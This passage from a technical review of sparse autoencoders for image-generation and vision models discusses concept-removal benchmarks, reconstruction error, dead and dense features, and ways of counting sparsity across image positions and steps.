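FID is more common in studies of concept removal. Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. SAeUron's FID was 61.43, the fourth lowest of ten methods. The best was 54.21 and the worst 182.01.

Kim and colleagues later compared three SAE methods on the same benchmark, including their own SAEParate, which trains the SAE to give different concepts more distinct features. Accuracy here combines how often a classifier no longer recognises the removed concept with how often it still recognises the others:

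| Method | Average accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAeUron | 94.0% | 62.15 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.9% | 56.15 |
| SAEParate | 97.1% | 63.98 |

The most accurate method had the worst FID, though it was only slightly worse than SAeUron's. SAeUron's FID differs by 0.72 between the two papers, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

Neither comparison includes the untouched model or a plain reconstruction, so SAeUron's FID of 61.43 doesn't show how much it degrades the images. The untouched model could score about 60, which would mean SAeUron does little damage, or 40, which would mean it makes the images much worse.

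In another experiment, Kim and colleagues did include the untouched model. They removed "naked woman" or "naked man" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated images from 1,000 ordinary captions in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs:

| | FID | CLIP score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched model | 71.63 | 31.06 |
| SAeUron, "naked woman" removed | 72.28 | 30.58 |
| SAeUron, "naked man" removed | 72.18 | 30.53 |
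| SAEParate, "naked woman" removed | 70.12 | 30.70 |
| SAEParate, "naked man" removed | 69.98 | 30.70 |

SAEParate had a better FID than the untouched model but a worse CLIP score. The edit may have improved FID only by moving the images slightly towards the COCO photographs. The sample is also small for FID, and the results have no margins of error, so they don't establish that removing nudity improves pictures in general. The lower CLIP score suggests that the method also affects some images unrelated to nudity.

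Tests on ordinary captions can miss damage to related concepts. When Kim and colleagues removed golden retrievers and kept 13 other breeds, SAeUron had a slightly higher CLIP score than SAEParate on COCO captions (28.56 against 28.39). But on dogs, SAeUron's FID was almost twice as high (214.15 against 112.34), and a classifier recognised the remaining breeds only 33.1 per cent of the time, against 77.2 per cent for SAEParate. A test of side effects should therefore include the concepts most similar to the one removed.

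### What the FID of an edited image mixes together

As the section on splicing showed, decoding edited coefficients without adding back the error term e passes on

h + D(s̃ − s) − e

The images then contain both the edit and the reconstruction error, and FID measures only their combined effect. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) avoids this by subtracting feature directions from the real activation. Its dictionary misses 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, but that part stays in the activations after the edit.

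It is unclear whether SAeUron's FID includes reconstruction error. Cywiński and Deja write that they preserve the error term, but Cassano and colleagues give a formula for SAeUron that omits it. The pseudocode in the SAeUron paper doesn't settle the question because it can't work as written: it adds the difference between two lists of 20,480 coefficients to an activation with 1,280 entries. If SAeUron drops the error term, it loses 18 to 20 per cent of the variance in the activations, even where it edits nothing.

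Strong edits can cause visible faults on their own. With Qwen as the judge, Cassano and colleagues found faults in 57 per cent of images after SAeUron removed an object, against 2 per cent for the untouched model. They also removed objects by subtracting a feature direction from the real activations of SDXL Turbo, which introduces no reconstruction error, and found faults in 61 per cent of images, against 1 per cent. SAeUron's 57 per cent therefore isn't good evidence of a poor reconstruction.

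Successful removal also worsens FID if the test includes the removed concept. Suppose one image in 20 shows a dog, dog images have a feature value of 10, and all other images have 0. A perfect edit that changes only the dog images, from 10 to 0, produces an FID of 5 against the untouched model's images. To measure side effects, one should calculate FID only on prompts that don't ask for the removed concept, and check the removal separately.

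### The missing control

Four runs with the same prompts and seeds would separate reconstruction damage from the effect of the edit:

| Run | Features edited? | Activation passed on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched | No | h |
| Plain reconstruction | No | h − e |
| Edit with error term | Yes | h + D(s̃ − s) |
| Edit without error term | Yes | h + D(s̃ − s) − e |

The difference between the first two runs is the reconstruction damage, and the difference between the first and third is the effect of the edit. In a run with many steps, each version should recompute h, e and the coefficients from its own latents at each step.

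The effects of reconstruction and editing on FID don't add up, so subtracting one FID from another won't isolate the effect of the edit. If the untouched images average 0 on some feature, plain reconstructions average 2, and edited reconstructions average 1, the plain reconstructions have an FID of 4 but the edited ones have an FID of 1. The edit has partly cancelled the reconstruction error, and a paper that reported only the second FID would make the dictionary look better than it is.

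A quick way to check the code is to keep the error term but edit nothing. The images should match the untouched model's, apart from rounding differences. If they don't, reconstruction error is probably affecting the edits.

With 10,000 prompts, 50 steps and two guidance passes per step, the four runs take 4 million passes through the denoiser. A few hundred prompts are enough for a first look with LPIPS and paired CLIP scores, and researchers could then compute FID only for the dictionaries that do well.

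## What do dead and dense features reveal?

Deleting a feature that never fires changes neither the reconstruction nor the image, so none of the measures discussed so far can detect it. Researchers find these dead features by counting how often each feature fires. The count also identifies dense features, which fire on a large share of inputs.

### The count depends on the window

Surkov and colleagues found no dead features in their finished SAEs, using a window of 10 million training vectors. Xu and colleagues report dictionary utilization, the share of features that fired in the last 256,000 training vectors before the chosen checkpoint. This window is about 39 times shorter, so rare features are more likely not to fire in it and to be counted as unused.

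Suppose a feature for the Taj Mahal fires at 100 of an image's 256 positions, but only one image in 10,000 shows the building. The feature should fire ten times on average in 256,000 vectors. But if those vectors come from 1,000 whole images, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them shows the Taj Mahal, in which case the feature looks dead. With 10 million vectors, or about 39,000 images, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Drawing the same number of vectors from many more images, with fewer from each, would lower both chances.

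Rarity can't explain the worst results, though. Over the same window, some of the dictionaries Xu and colleagues trained used all their features, while others used less than 1 per cent of theirs.

### How features die

Before applying TopK and ReLU, the encoder gives each feature a score. At the start of training, when the offsets are usually zero, the score is the dot product of the activation h with the feature's encoder weights w. It has two parts, where μ is the average activation:

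score = w · μ + w · (h − μ)

Part of a feature's pre-activation is the same for every input. Suppose one channel is always close to 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that channel adds about 10 to the pre-activation, so the feature fires on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the feature never fires.

Simon and colleagues found that this accounts for much of the feature death in many networks. They measure its severity with the ratio

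γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviations of the channels. If a feature's score is always negative, ReLU kills it. The predicted share of features that start out dead in this way is

Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and C is about 4.26 when the test uses 100,000 vectors. The formula predicts almost no dead features at γ = 1, 20 per cent at γ = 5 and 42 per cent at γ = 20. Testing on more vectors helps only a little. With 10 million vectors, C is 5.2 and the formula predicts 15 per cent at γ = 5 instead of 20.

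TopK can also kill features with positive scores if other features always score higher. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, as many as 99.2 per cent could start out dead if the same 64 always scored highest.

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of features dead at the start for 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for deaths from ReLU and 0.89 for deaths from TopK.

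Some of these features recover during training. In tests on artificial data with γ = 20, features that had been outscored in the TopK selection became active again within about 200,000 updates, as the higher-scoring features weakened. Features with permanently negative scores recovered only as the SAE's offset b moved towards μ. When γ was 30 or more, b had covered 50 to 70 per cent of the distance to μ after 2 million updates, and 75 to 90 per cent of all features were still dead.

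Features can also die later in training if the learning rate is too high or the sparsity penalty too strong.

### Ways to keep features alive

One remedy for dead features, called resampling, periodically resets them to point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. Another is the auxiliary loss described in the first section. In the formula Surkov and colleagues give, dead features are trained to reconstruct the whole activation, whereas Xu and colleagues train them to reconstruct only the error term.

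Surkov and colleagues also used tied initialisation, which starts each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction. This makes the feature respond to activations in that direction from the start of training, but it does not remove the constant w · μ.

The auxiliary loss has a similar limitation. It applies ReLU to the dead features' scores, so a feature with a negative score still gets no training signal. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries on a middle layer of ESM3, a protein model, and ended with about 75 per cent of features dead without the auxiliary loss and 25 per cent with it.

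Centring reduced the figure to nearly zero. It starts b at μ instead of zero, which removes the constant part of every score. Simon and colleagues usually start b at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, because it works better than the average in some models.

Centring alone isn't enough when a few directions hold nearly all the variance. Suppose activations have two independent, normally distributed values with an average of 0 and standard deviations of 30 and 1. Three features have directions (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and only the highest-scoring one is active on each vector. The third is active only when the second value is positive and more than three times the size of the first, which happens on 0.35 per cent of vectors. In a real dictionary, thousands of competing features could reduce that to zero. Whitening gives both values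 a standard deviation of 1, and the third feature is then active on 10.2 per cent of vectors.

Simon and colleagues found an extreme case in the genomic model Evo 1, where four of the 4,096 principal components accounted for 99 per cent of the variance. Even with centring, 73 per cent of features were dead at the start, but whitening reduced this to zero.

### Feature death in FLUX.1

Shabalin and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent of their SAE features for FLUX.1 died without normalisation, with or without the auxiliary loss. Fewer than 1,000 features stayed alive, but these seemed interpretable, and explained variance could still exceed 60 per cent. After whitening, fewer than 30 per cent of features died.

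They attribute the dead features to the concentration of variance described earlier. An SAE can reach a fairly high EV by reconstructing only the first few dozen principal components, and its active features end up in the same small subspace.

The high-variance directions largely coincide with individual channels. This probably explains why dividing each channel by its own standard deviation, without rotating onto principal components, worked about as well as full whitening. Shabalin and colleagues don't know what these channels do, but suggest they may encode position, the noise in the latent, or information from CLIP.

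Both kinds of normalisation also subtract the average, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from centring alone. One could find out by computing γ for the raw activations and training one more SAE with centring but no rescaling.

That might also explain why Surkov and colleagues had no dead features in SDXL Turbo. They trained on a block's update rather than the running sum, which may carry large constant values from earlier blocks. Their dictionaries were also small, with at most four features per channel.

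### What 150 dictionaries show

Xu and colleagues trained one SAE for every combination of:

- two one-step image generators, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt
- five layers (2, 8, 14, 20 and 26)
- three types of SAE (L1, TopK and JumpReLU)
- five input settings: no change, centring on the average, centring on the geometric median, LayerNorm, and division by a constant.

Each dictionary had 18,432 features, 16 times the number of channels. Besides utilization, the study measured visual-evidence coverage, the share of features that fire in at least 64 of 1,000 test images. It estimated this coverage from a sample of 184 features per dictionary.

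Coverage shows whether there are enough images to work out what a feature means, but it penalises rare concepts. A feature must fire in 6.4 per cent of images to count, so the Taj Mahal feature would fail even if it were perfectly reliable.

This table shows six of the dictionaries. The last column is a rough estimate of how often the average used feature fires, obtained by dividing L0 by the number of features used:

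| Dictionary | EV | Features used | Coverage | Average firing rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitro layer 2, TopK, not centred | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 23% |
| Nitro layer 2, TopK, centred on average | 0.9997 | 7.4% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Nitro layer 2, JumpReLU, not centred | 0.9993 | 0.3% | 1.1% | about 90% |
| SANA layer 2, TopK, centred on average | 0.9958 | 35.0% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| SANA layer 2, TopK, centred on median | 0.9958 | 97.9% | 47.3% | 0.4% |
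| Nitro layer 26, TopK, centred on average | 0.9450 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.3% |

The first dictionary uses only about 276 features. Because 64 features must fire on every vector, the average used feature fires on nearly a quarter of the vectors. Only one of the 184 sampled features had enough visual evidence. The JumpReLU dictionary uses even fewer features, about 55, and 51 of them fire on a typical vector, so it is barely a sparse code despite an EV of 0.9993.

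Centring increased utilization in every matched comparison, though only slightly for the first dictionary, and coverage did not change. Perhaps a few directions hold most of the variance at that layer. Simon and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of several other networks, where whitening fixed it. Xu and colleagues did not try whitening, the obvious next experiment.

The two centred SANA dictionaries have the same EV and L0, but one used almost three times as many features as the other, a gap that EV did not reflect. With only one training run per setting, we can't tell how much of this gap is due to chance.

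Comparing layers by EV would be even more misleading. In all 30 matched pairs, layer 26 had a lower EV than layer 2 but higher utilization.

The share of features used also varied widely with the type of SAE. The median centred TopK dictionary used about 99 per cent of its features, while no JumpReLU dictionary used more than 24 per cent. But only the TopK SAEs had an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the three activation rules.

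Xu and colleagues also built a searchable index for each layer-14 dictionary, containing every feature that fired in at least 64 of 10,000 images. For L1 and JumpReLU, centring made the index 1.8 to 4.4 times as large. In SANA-Sprint, for example, centring an L1 dictionary on the average increased its index from 3,661 features to 15,754. The TopK index grew less, from 14,206 features to 18,298, because it was already large. A later section covers whether a larger index gives better control over images.

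### Do dead features do any harm?

A dead feature doesn't directly harm the image, but it wastes memory. Each of these dictionaries has about 42 million encoder and decoder weights, and in the first dictionary in the table, nearly all of them belong to unused features.

More seriously, too few features remain to represent everything else. If 276 features have to cover the contents of millions of images, each may have to stand for several unrelated things.

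There is good evidence for this in ESM3, where Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a feature that detected them reliably:

| Features in dictionary | Not centred | Centred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 61 concepts | 100 concepts |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred dictionary found more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. The gain can't all be attributed to having more live features, because fewer of the surviving features fire on every input after centring.

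A direct test would compare a large dictionary that has 276 live features with one trained with only 276 features. If the two reconstruct equally well and learn the same concepts, the dead features only wasted memory. If the small dictionary does better, something about how the large one was trained also made its live features worse.

Average interpretability scores can hide the problem because they usually leave out dead features. Xu and colleagues measured how similar the image patches for each feature were, using only features with enough evidence. Centred JumpReLU dictionaries had a slightly higher median score than centred TopK ones (0.234 and 0.225), but their median coverage was 6.0 per cent, compared with 75.3 per cent for TopK. Interpretability scores should therefore be reported with the number of features that qualified.

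### How to find dense features

To find dense features, one runs the dictionary on held-out images and records how often each feature fires. Researchers choose different thresholds. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a language-model feature dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Lei and Yao use 90 per cent when filtering features in SDXL.

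Sparsity limits how many dense features there can be. If k features fire at each position, at most k/f features can have a firing rate above f. With k = 64, for example, at most 640 features can fire at more than 10 per cent of positions. Counting images instead of positions gives higher rates, as the next section explains.

In a model with many steps, it is best to measure firing rates separately at each noise level, because a feature that fires everywhere in the first five of 50 steps and never again has an overall rate of only 10 per cent.

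### Artefacts or real signals?

Researchers disagree about what dense features mean in language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the two densest features in GPT-2 small tracked a token's position in the text. But the ten densest features often included pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the less dense feature in each pair seemed uninterpretable. The paper suggests that these pairs are a training failure, in which one feature cancels out the other's mistakes.

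Sun and colleagues offer a more benign explanation. SAE coefficients can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If an image model had a direction for brightness, for example, one feature could represent lighter areas and another, pointing the opposite way, could represent darker ones.

The cancellation theory requires both features in a pair to fire on the same token. According to the workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, most dense features have an opposite partner that never fires on the same token as they do. This favours Sun and colleagues' explanation, at least for the SAEs in that study.

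Sun and colleagues also ran a more direct experiment on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from one layer's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left, and few dense features appeared. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features still appeared. This is strong evidence that dense features reflect something in the activations.

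Some dense features may have no distinct meaning of their own. In the workshop paper, SAEs trained from different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different features within it. Sun and colleagues linked some dense features to position in a sentence, parts of speech and the model's uncertainty about the next token. They explained fewer than half of the dense features and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

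The main evidence that these features are artefacts is that they are hard to interpret. In a protein-structure model, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that almost no high-frequency feature had a clear meaning. But the usual method is to look for what the examples that activate a feature most strongly have in common, which suits rare concepts better than a quantity present almost everywhere. Some of the features that Sun and colleagues linked to uncertainty also looked meaningless from examples, but removing them showed what they did.

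One response is to penalise dense features during training. A commenter on the forum post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that this could split a real dense subspace into rarer features that look more interpretable but describe the model less accurately. It would be safer to find out what the dense features do before penalising them.

### Testing dense features in image models

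A comparison by Lei and Yao suggests that some very dense features in diffusion models carry visible content, though it covers only one style. Before choosing which features to suppress, they exclude any that fire more than 90 per cent of the time in a given block, so that generic features don't crowd out specific ones. When they tried to remove a cyberpunk style, the results differed with and without this filter. They note that style features are often spread across the whole picture, so the filter can easily discard them.

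Dense features could plausibly represent brightness, position, noise level or time step, because every part of every image has them. Surkov and colleagues found evidence that position is available to the network. They trained linear classifiers to predict image position from the activations entering four SDXL Turbo blocks, and the classifiers were right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. But the SAEs describe what those blocks add to the activations, so they may not need a position feature.

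A first test is to see how well each quantity predicts the feature's coefficient. A second is to remove the feature and look at the images:

| Possible meaning | Compare the coefficient with | What removal might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | Average brightness of the matching square of pixels | Flatten contrast or shift the overall brightness |
| Position | Row and column in the grid | Disturb the framing or move objects |
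| Noise level | σₜ | Leave noise behind or smooth away detail |
| Time step | Step number, with σₜ held fixed | Have effects that depend on the number of steps |

Noise level (σₜ) and step number are easy to confuse because each step in a normal run has its own noise level. Running the same model with 20 and 50 steps helps separate them. A feature that behaves the same way whenever σₜ is the same tracks noise level rather than step number. Lei and Yao found that activation strengths change markedly during denoising, so a correlation with σₜ alone is weak evidence of a dedicated noise feature.

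As with the ablation of whole blocks, it matters whether one sets the feature to zero or to its average. If its coefficient is always between 19 and 21, setting it to zero shifts the activation a long way, but setting it to its average of 20 removes only the part that varies:

h − (s − 20)d

If zeroing a feature's coefficient damages the image but replacing it with its average does not, the feature mostly acts as a constant offset. Centring the activations and retraining the SAE might then remove it.

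If a dense feature has an opposite partner, one should remove both, because removing only one leaves half of the signal. A fair control removes the same number of non-dense features or adds random changes of the same size.

Researchers could also repeat the Gemma retraining experiment on a diffusion model. If removing the dense subspace prevents new dense features from forming, dense features probably reflect the denoiser's activations. If just as many form again, SAE training is the more likely cause.

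## What does sparsity mean when every image position has its own code?

Researchers usually report L0 per position, but people look at whole images, which most models produce over many steps. The same L0 of 10 can therefore correspond to very different amounts of information.

### Counting by position, image and trajectory

Take a 16×16 feature map, a dictionary of 5,120 features and k = 10. If all ten features fire at every position, the counts for one guidance pass are:

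| What one counts over | Non-zero coefficients | Distinct features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One position, one step | 10 | 10 |
| Whole image, one step | 2,560 | 10 to 2,560 |
| One position, 50 steps | 500 | 10 to 500 |
| Whole image, 50 steps | 128,000 | 10 to 5,120 |

The number of distinct features matters to someone who wants to read the code. When L0 is 10 at every position, the positions could all use the same ten features, which a person can inspect in a few minutes. They could also share no features, in which case one step of one image involves half the dictionary.

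L0 per image also depends on the size of the map. Xu and colleagues define L0 as the average number of positive coefficients per position. Their test images have 1,024 positions in SANA-Sprint and 4,096 in Nitro-1-PixArt. A TopK dictionary with an L0 of 64 therefore uses 65,536 coefficients for a SANA image and 262,144 for a Nitro image.

### How one feature can be both sparse and dense

Suppose a feature fires at 1 per cent of all positions on 16×16 maps. If it fires at each position independently, the chance that it appears somewhere in a given image is

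1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92 per cent

Now suppose the feature fires in patches, each covering a tenth of an image, with at most one patch per image. It then appears in only 10 per cent of images. The feature is sparse in both cases if we count positions, but dense in the scattered case if we count images.

A larger map widens the gap. With 32×32 positions, the scattered feature appears in 99.997 per cent of images, while the patchy one still appears in 10 per cent.

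Lei and Yao exclude dense features using a 90 per cent limit, which could refer to positions or images. Their dictionary has k = 20, so at most 22 features can fire at more than 90 per cent of positions. Many more could fire somewhere in 90 per cent of images, including our scattered feature, which fires at only 1 per cent of positions.

The visual-evidence coverage that Xu and colleagues report is an image count, so it favours larger maps. A feature with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of firing at each position appears in about 5 per cent of SANA images and 18 per cent of Nitro images. It would pass Xu and colleagues' 6.4 per cent threshold only in Nitro. Real features are rarely so scattered, but coverage scores from the two models still aren't directly comparable.

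### What gets its own code

Surkov and colleagues encode each position separately with a TopK rule, as do Cywiński and Deja. The method of He and colleagues also encodes each position separately, but uses an L1 penalty, so the number of active features can vary across the image. In all three cases, the code records where each feature fires, and the decoder can rebuild the whole feature map.

In an earlier paper, *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) averaged each Stable Diffusion feature map over its positions to get one vector of 1,280 numbers, then trained an SAE with k = 32 on these vectors. An image therefore has 32 active features in total at each step. Encoding each position of a 16×16 map separately with the same k would take 8,192 coefficients.

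The short code suited their purpose of finding out what kinds of images different layers distinguish. On photographs of pets, for example, features in one of the later layers often picked out particular breeds. But averaging discards most information about location, and small objects contribute little to the average. If a feature has a coefficient of 10 at three of 256 positions and zero elsewhere, its average is only 0.12. The decoder also returns a single average vector, which can't replace the full map.

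ReSAE, from Yeung and colleagues, uses a single code at each position to cover all six recorded steps, so its average of 50 active features comes to about eight per step. One coefficient can describe something that persists through much of the run, whereas separate codes for each step would have to repeat it.

ReSAE's full description includes both the code and a linear model for each position at each of the five transitions between recorded steps. Stable Diffusion 1.5's middle block has 8×8 positions and 1,280 channels, so these models contain about 524 million weights, compared with 29 million in the decoder. The weights are stored once and reused for every image, but L0 doesn't count them.

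Huang and colleagues tried randomly sampling positions with TIDE, which reduces repetition in the training data. The trained SAE still produces a code for every position, so sampling does not change how many coefficients it needs to describe an image.

### More features in the centre

Cywiński and Deja found that their BatchTopK SAEs used more features in the centre of the image than near the borders. They connect this to LAION, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

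An average L0 doesn't show how unevenly features are spread across positions. With an average of 10 on a 16×16 map, for example, the central 8×8 positions could use 16 features each and the other 192 positions eight each. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients, which may not be the ones that matter most to the picture, so a faint but important object near the edge could get too few features.

With the fixed k that Cywiński and Deja use during generation, central positions in the example would lose six features on average, and outer positions would gain two that would usually have been zero during training. Mapping L0 and explained variance by position under the generation setting would show whether this hurts the reconstruction.

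### Is 5 per cent sparse?

Huang and colleagues report 5 per cent sparsity for TIDE. If that is the share of features active at each position, the version with 73,728 features uses about 3,686 coefficients to describe each vector.

PixArt-α's layers pass on vectors with only 1,152 entries. The code would therefore contain more than three times as many non-zero numbers as the vector it describes. The paper also gives the sizes as d and 16d, with d = 4,608, which is the width of the hidden layer inside each of PixArt's MLPs. If TIDE encodes those wider vectors, the number of active features is 80 per cent of the number of entries. The same percentage applies to any dictionary 16 times as large as its input:

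0.05 × 16d = 0.8d

Surkov and colleagues' dictionaries with k = 10 use less than 1 per cent as many coefficients as there are entries.

With so many coefficients, low reconstruction error is not surprising. Suppose a space has 1,152 dimensions and we pick 922 random directions, again 80 per cent. If coefficients can be positive or negative, the best fit using those directions captures 80 per cent of a vector's squared length on average, without any training. Using 1,152 independent directions, the fit is exact for every vector. The comparison with an SAE is imperfect because SAE coefficients can't be negative, but an SAE can also choose its directions to suit each vector.

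The 5 per cent could be TIDE's sparsity target rather than the measured share, because the training loss includes a penalty for missing that target. Reporting the average number of non-zero coefficients per position would settle this.

Comparing TIDE with a standard SAE is still useful because both use the same sparsity setting. But Huang and colleagues also say TIDE has lower reconstruction error than SAEs for U-Nets and most language models. If TIDE uses thousands of active features per vector and the others use tens, its lower error is weak evidence that it learns better features.

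### Why neighbouring positions repeat each other

A patch of sky usually covers many positions, and the vectors at those positions have much in common. Convolution and attention make them more similar by mixing information between positions. If a value at one position has a correlation of 0.9 with the same value at a neighbouring position, the neighbouring value alone accounts for 81 per cent of its variance.

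Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, measured this overlap in DINOv2. They predicted each position's activation from its neighbours, then from the same number of randomly chosen positions in the same image. The neighbours predicted it better, so the overlap comes partly from proximity and not just from belonging to the same image. From the first layer to the last, nearby positions were also more alike than distant ones.

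A standard SAE ignores how an image's positions are arranged. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the positions leaves the training loss unchanged, as long as the codes move with them. Training therefore gives a feature that covers a whole dog no advantage over one that covers the same number of scattered positions. In their examples, features often have holes inside the object they should represent, and adjacent positions use different features for the same thing.

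A denoiser could have more or less overlap than DINOv2. The overlap probably also changes during generation, since early latents are mostly noise. Repeating the test with shuffled neighbours at several noise levels would measure it.

### Dictionaries that use the layout

One remedy is to calculate each position's coefficients from a small area around it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an SAE that does this with a convolutional encoder, keeping the same TopK rule and decoder. This could help the encoder distinguish a green patch of a tree from a green patch of a lawn. But each position still needs its own k coefficients, and the loss still doesn't reward neighbours for using the same features.

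In an older design, from *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), one coefficient could also draw a shape covering many pixels, because the convolutional decoder used 11×11 filters. Without a sparsity rule, such networks learned useless filters that copied the image. The paper's spatial rule prevented this by keeping only the largest coefficient in each feature's map. On a 16×16 map, that would reduce a feature from as many as 256 coefficients to one, but the same feature could then no longer represent two separate dogs.

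Another approach adds penalties that favour whole regions. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) divides each image into regions of nearby positions that attend to each other. It measures a feature's strength in a region as the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients there. The group sparsity penalty adds up these strengths, while the exclusive sparsity penalty squares each feature's total across regions.

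Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1 at four positions. Leaving constant factors aside, the penalties are:

| Where the feature fires | L1 | Group sparsity | Exclusive sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four positions in one region | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One position in each of four regions | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Liao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. In layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active area and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Across layers, L0 fell by about 61 on average from a setting of k = 256, while explained variance stayed above 99 per cent.

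Using fewer features for almost the same reconstruction is a real gain. The improvement in overlap is weaker evidence, because the test regions come from the same grouping method used in training. The exclusive penalty might also cause problems in a diffusion model, because it discourages one feature from covering several regions. For example, a cartoon style should affect the whole picture, and grass can grow on both sides of a path.

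Mencattini and colleagues' Spatial-SAE allows for both shared content and local detail. It encodes each position in two steps:

1. Predict part of the activation from the neighbours alone, using one set of features.
2. Subtract that prediction and encode the remainder with a second set.

Yeung and colleagues do something similar across time by subtracting what can be predicted from the previous step. Spatial-SAE's loss also encourages neighbouring positions to have similar coefficients for the first set of features and contrasting ones for the second. For the first set, the penalty is based on squared differences between neighbours. Along a row of six positions, coefficients of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 give a penalty of 1, while 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 give a penalty of 5, although L0 is 3 in both cases.

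On DINOv2, TopK dictionaries' score on a test of how well single features detect labelled categories rose from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 would match a classifier that uses the whole activation. Other measures of interpretability also improved for all four types of SAE tested. However, reconstruction was less accurate, especially for patterns that change quickly from one position to the next. The standard SAE explained more of the variance, by 0.11 for the smoothest patterns and 0.37 for the fastest-changing ones.

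Mencattini and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because most concepts cover continuous areas. That is reasonable for recognising objects, but a denoiser also has to render edges, hair and fabric. A Spatial-SAE might therefore give clearer features but blur the spliced image. The earlier experiment with a fine checkerboard suggests, however, that a denoiser can correct some errors that change rapidly across positions. Measuring LPIPS after splicing would show which effect is larger.

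Dictionaries can also become smoother across the image without any spatial penalty. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with small blocks of directions that switch on together. A block can represent a face, for example, while its coefficients distinguish the eyes from the nose. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, these blocks covered images more smoothly than ordinary SAE features at every sparsity level tested. Some of the fragmentation may therefore arise because an ordinary SAE has to divide one varied concept among several features. Fel and colleagues also trained block dictionaries on SDXL, but used those to steer images rather than to measure reconstruction.

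### Counting bits instead of features

L0 counts every active feature equally, whether the encoder chose it from 640 options or 73,728. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) likewise measures a code by its number of active features. Description length is a more complete measure. It is the number of bits needed to send the code to someone who already has the dictionary.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a simple upper estimate:

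bits per vector = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

B is the number of bits used for each coefficient's value, and log₂ D is the number needed to identify which of the D features it belongs to. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, the code takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison shows that the code is compact, although it isn't like-for-like because the SAE loses some information.

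Description length can penalise sparsity that comes from adding redundant features. Suppose that "red" and "car" each apply to half of all inputs, independently. A dictionary with just these two features has an average L0 of 1. Adding a third feature for "red car", and using the other two only when it doesn't apply, lowers L0 to 0.75. But the description grows from 2 bits to 2.4, even with an efficient code for each feature. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions came from features resembling pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries stored nearly whole digits, and denser ones used small fragments.

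The formula also helps to explain why some smaller dictionaries with a larger k did better in the SDXL Turbo splicing tests than their explained variance suggested. Here are the bits per position for down.2.1, again with B = 7:

| k | Features | Bits per position | LPIPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 640 | 82 | 0.338 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 97 | 0.304 |
| 10 | 640 | 163 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 193 | 0.258 |
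| 20 | 640 | 326 | 0.229 |
| 20 | 5,120 | 386 | 0.219 |

Doubling k doubles the number of bits, but making the dictionary eight times as large adds only 18 per cent. At 326 bits, interpolating linearly between the larger dictionary's two nearest results gives an LPIPS of about 0.231, almost the same as the smaller dictionary's 0.229. At 163 bits, the larger dictionary does better, with about 0.272 against 0.289. The other three blocks give similar results. The smaller dictionary's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from its longer code.

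TIDE does badly by this measure if 5 per cent of its features are active at each position. With a dictionary 16 times as large as its input, sending the sparse code would take about 45 per cent more bits than sending the original vector at 7 bits per entry, even if the code lists the active features efficiently.

The calculations so far treat each position separately, so they don't distinguish scattered features from patchy ones. Suppose a feature from a dictionary of 5,120 covers a 5×5 square on a 16×16 map. Naming it separately at all 25 positions takes 308 bits. Naming it once and giving two opposite corners of the square takes 28 bits. Either way, the coefficients need up to 175 more bits, or fewer if neighbouring values are similar. A description length for the whole image would therefore favour features that cover continuous areas, while still allowing a feature to appear in several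 regions.

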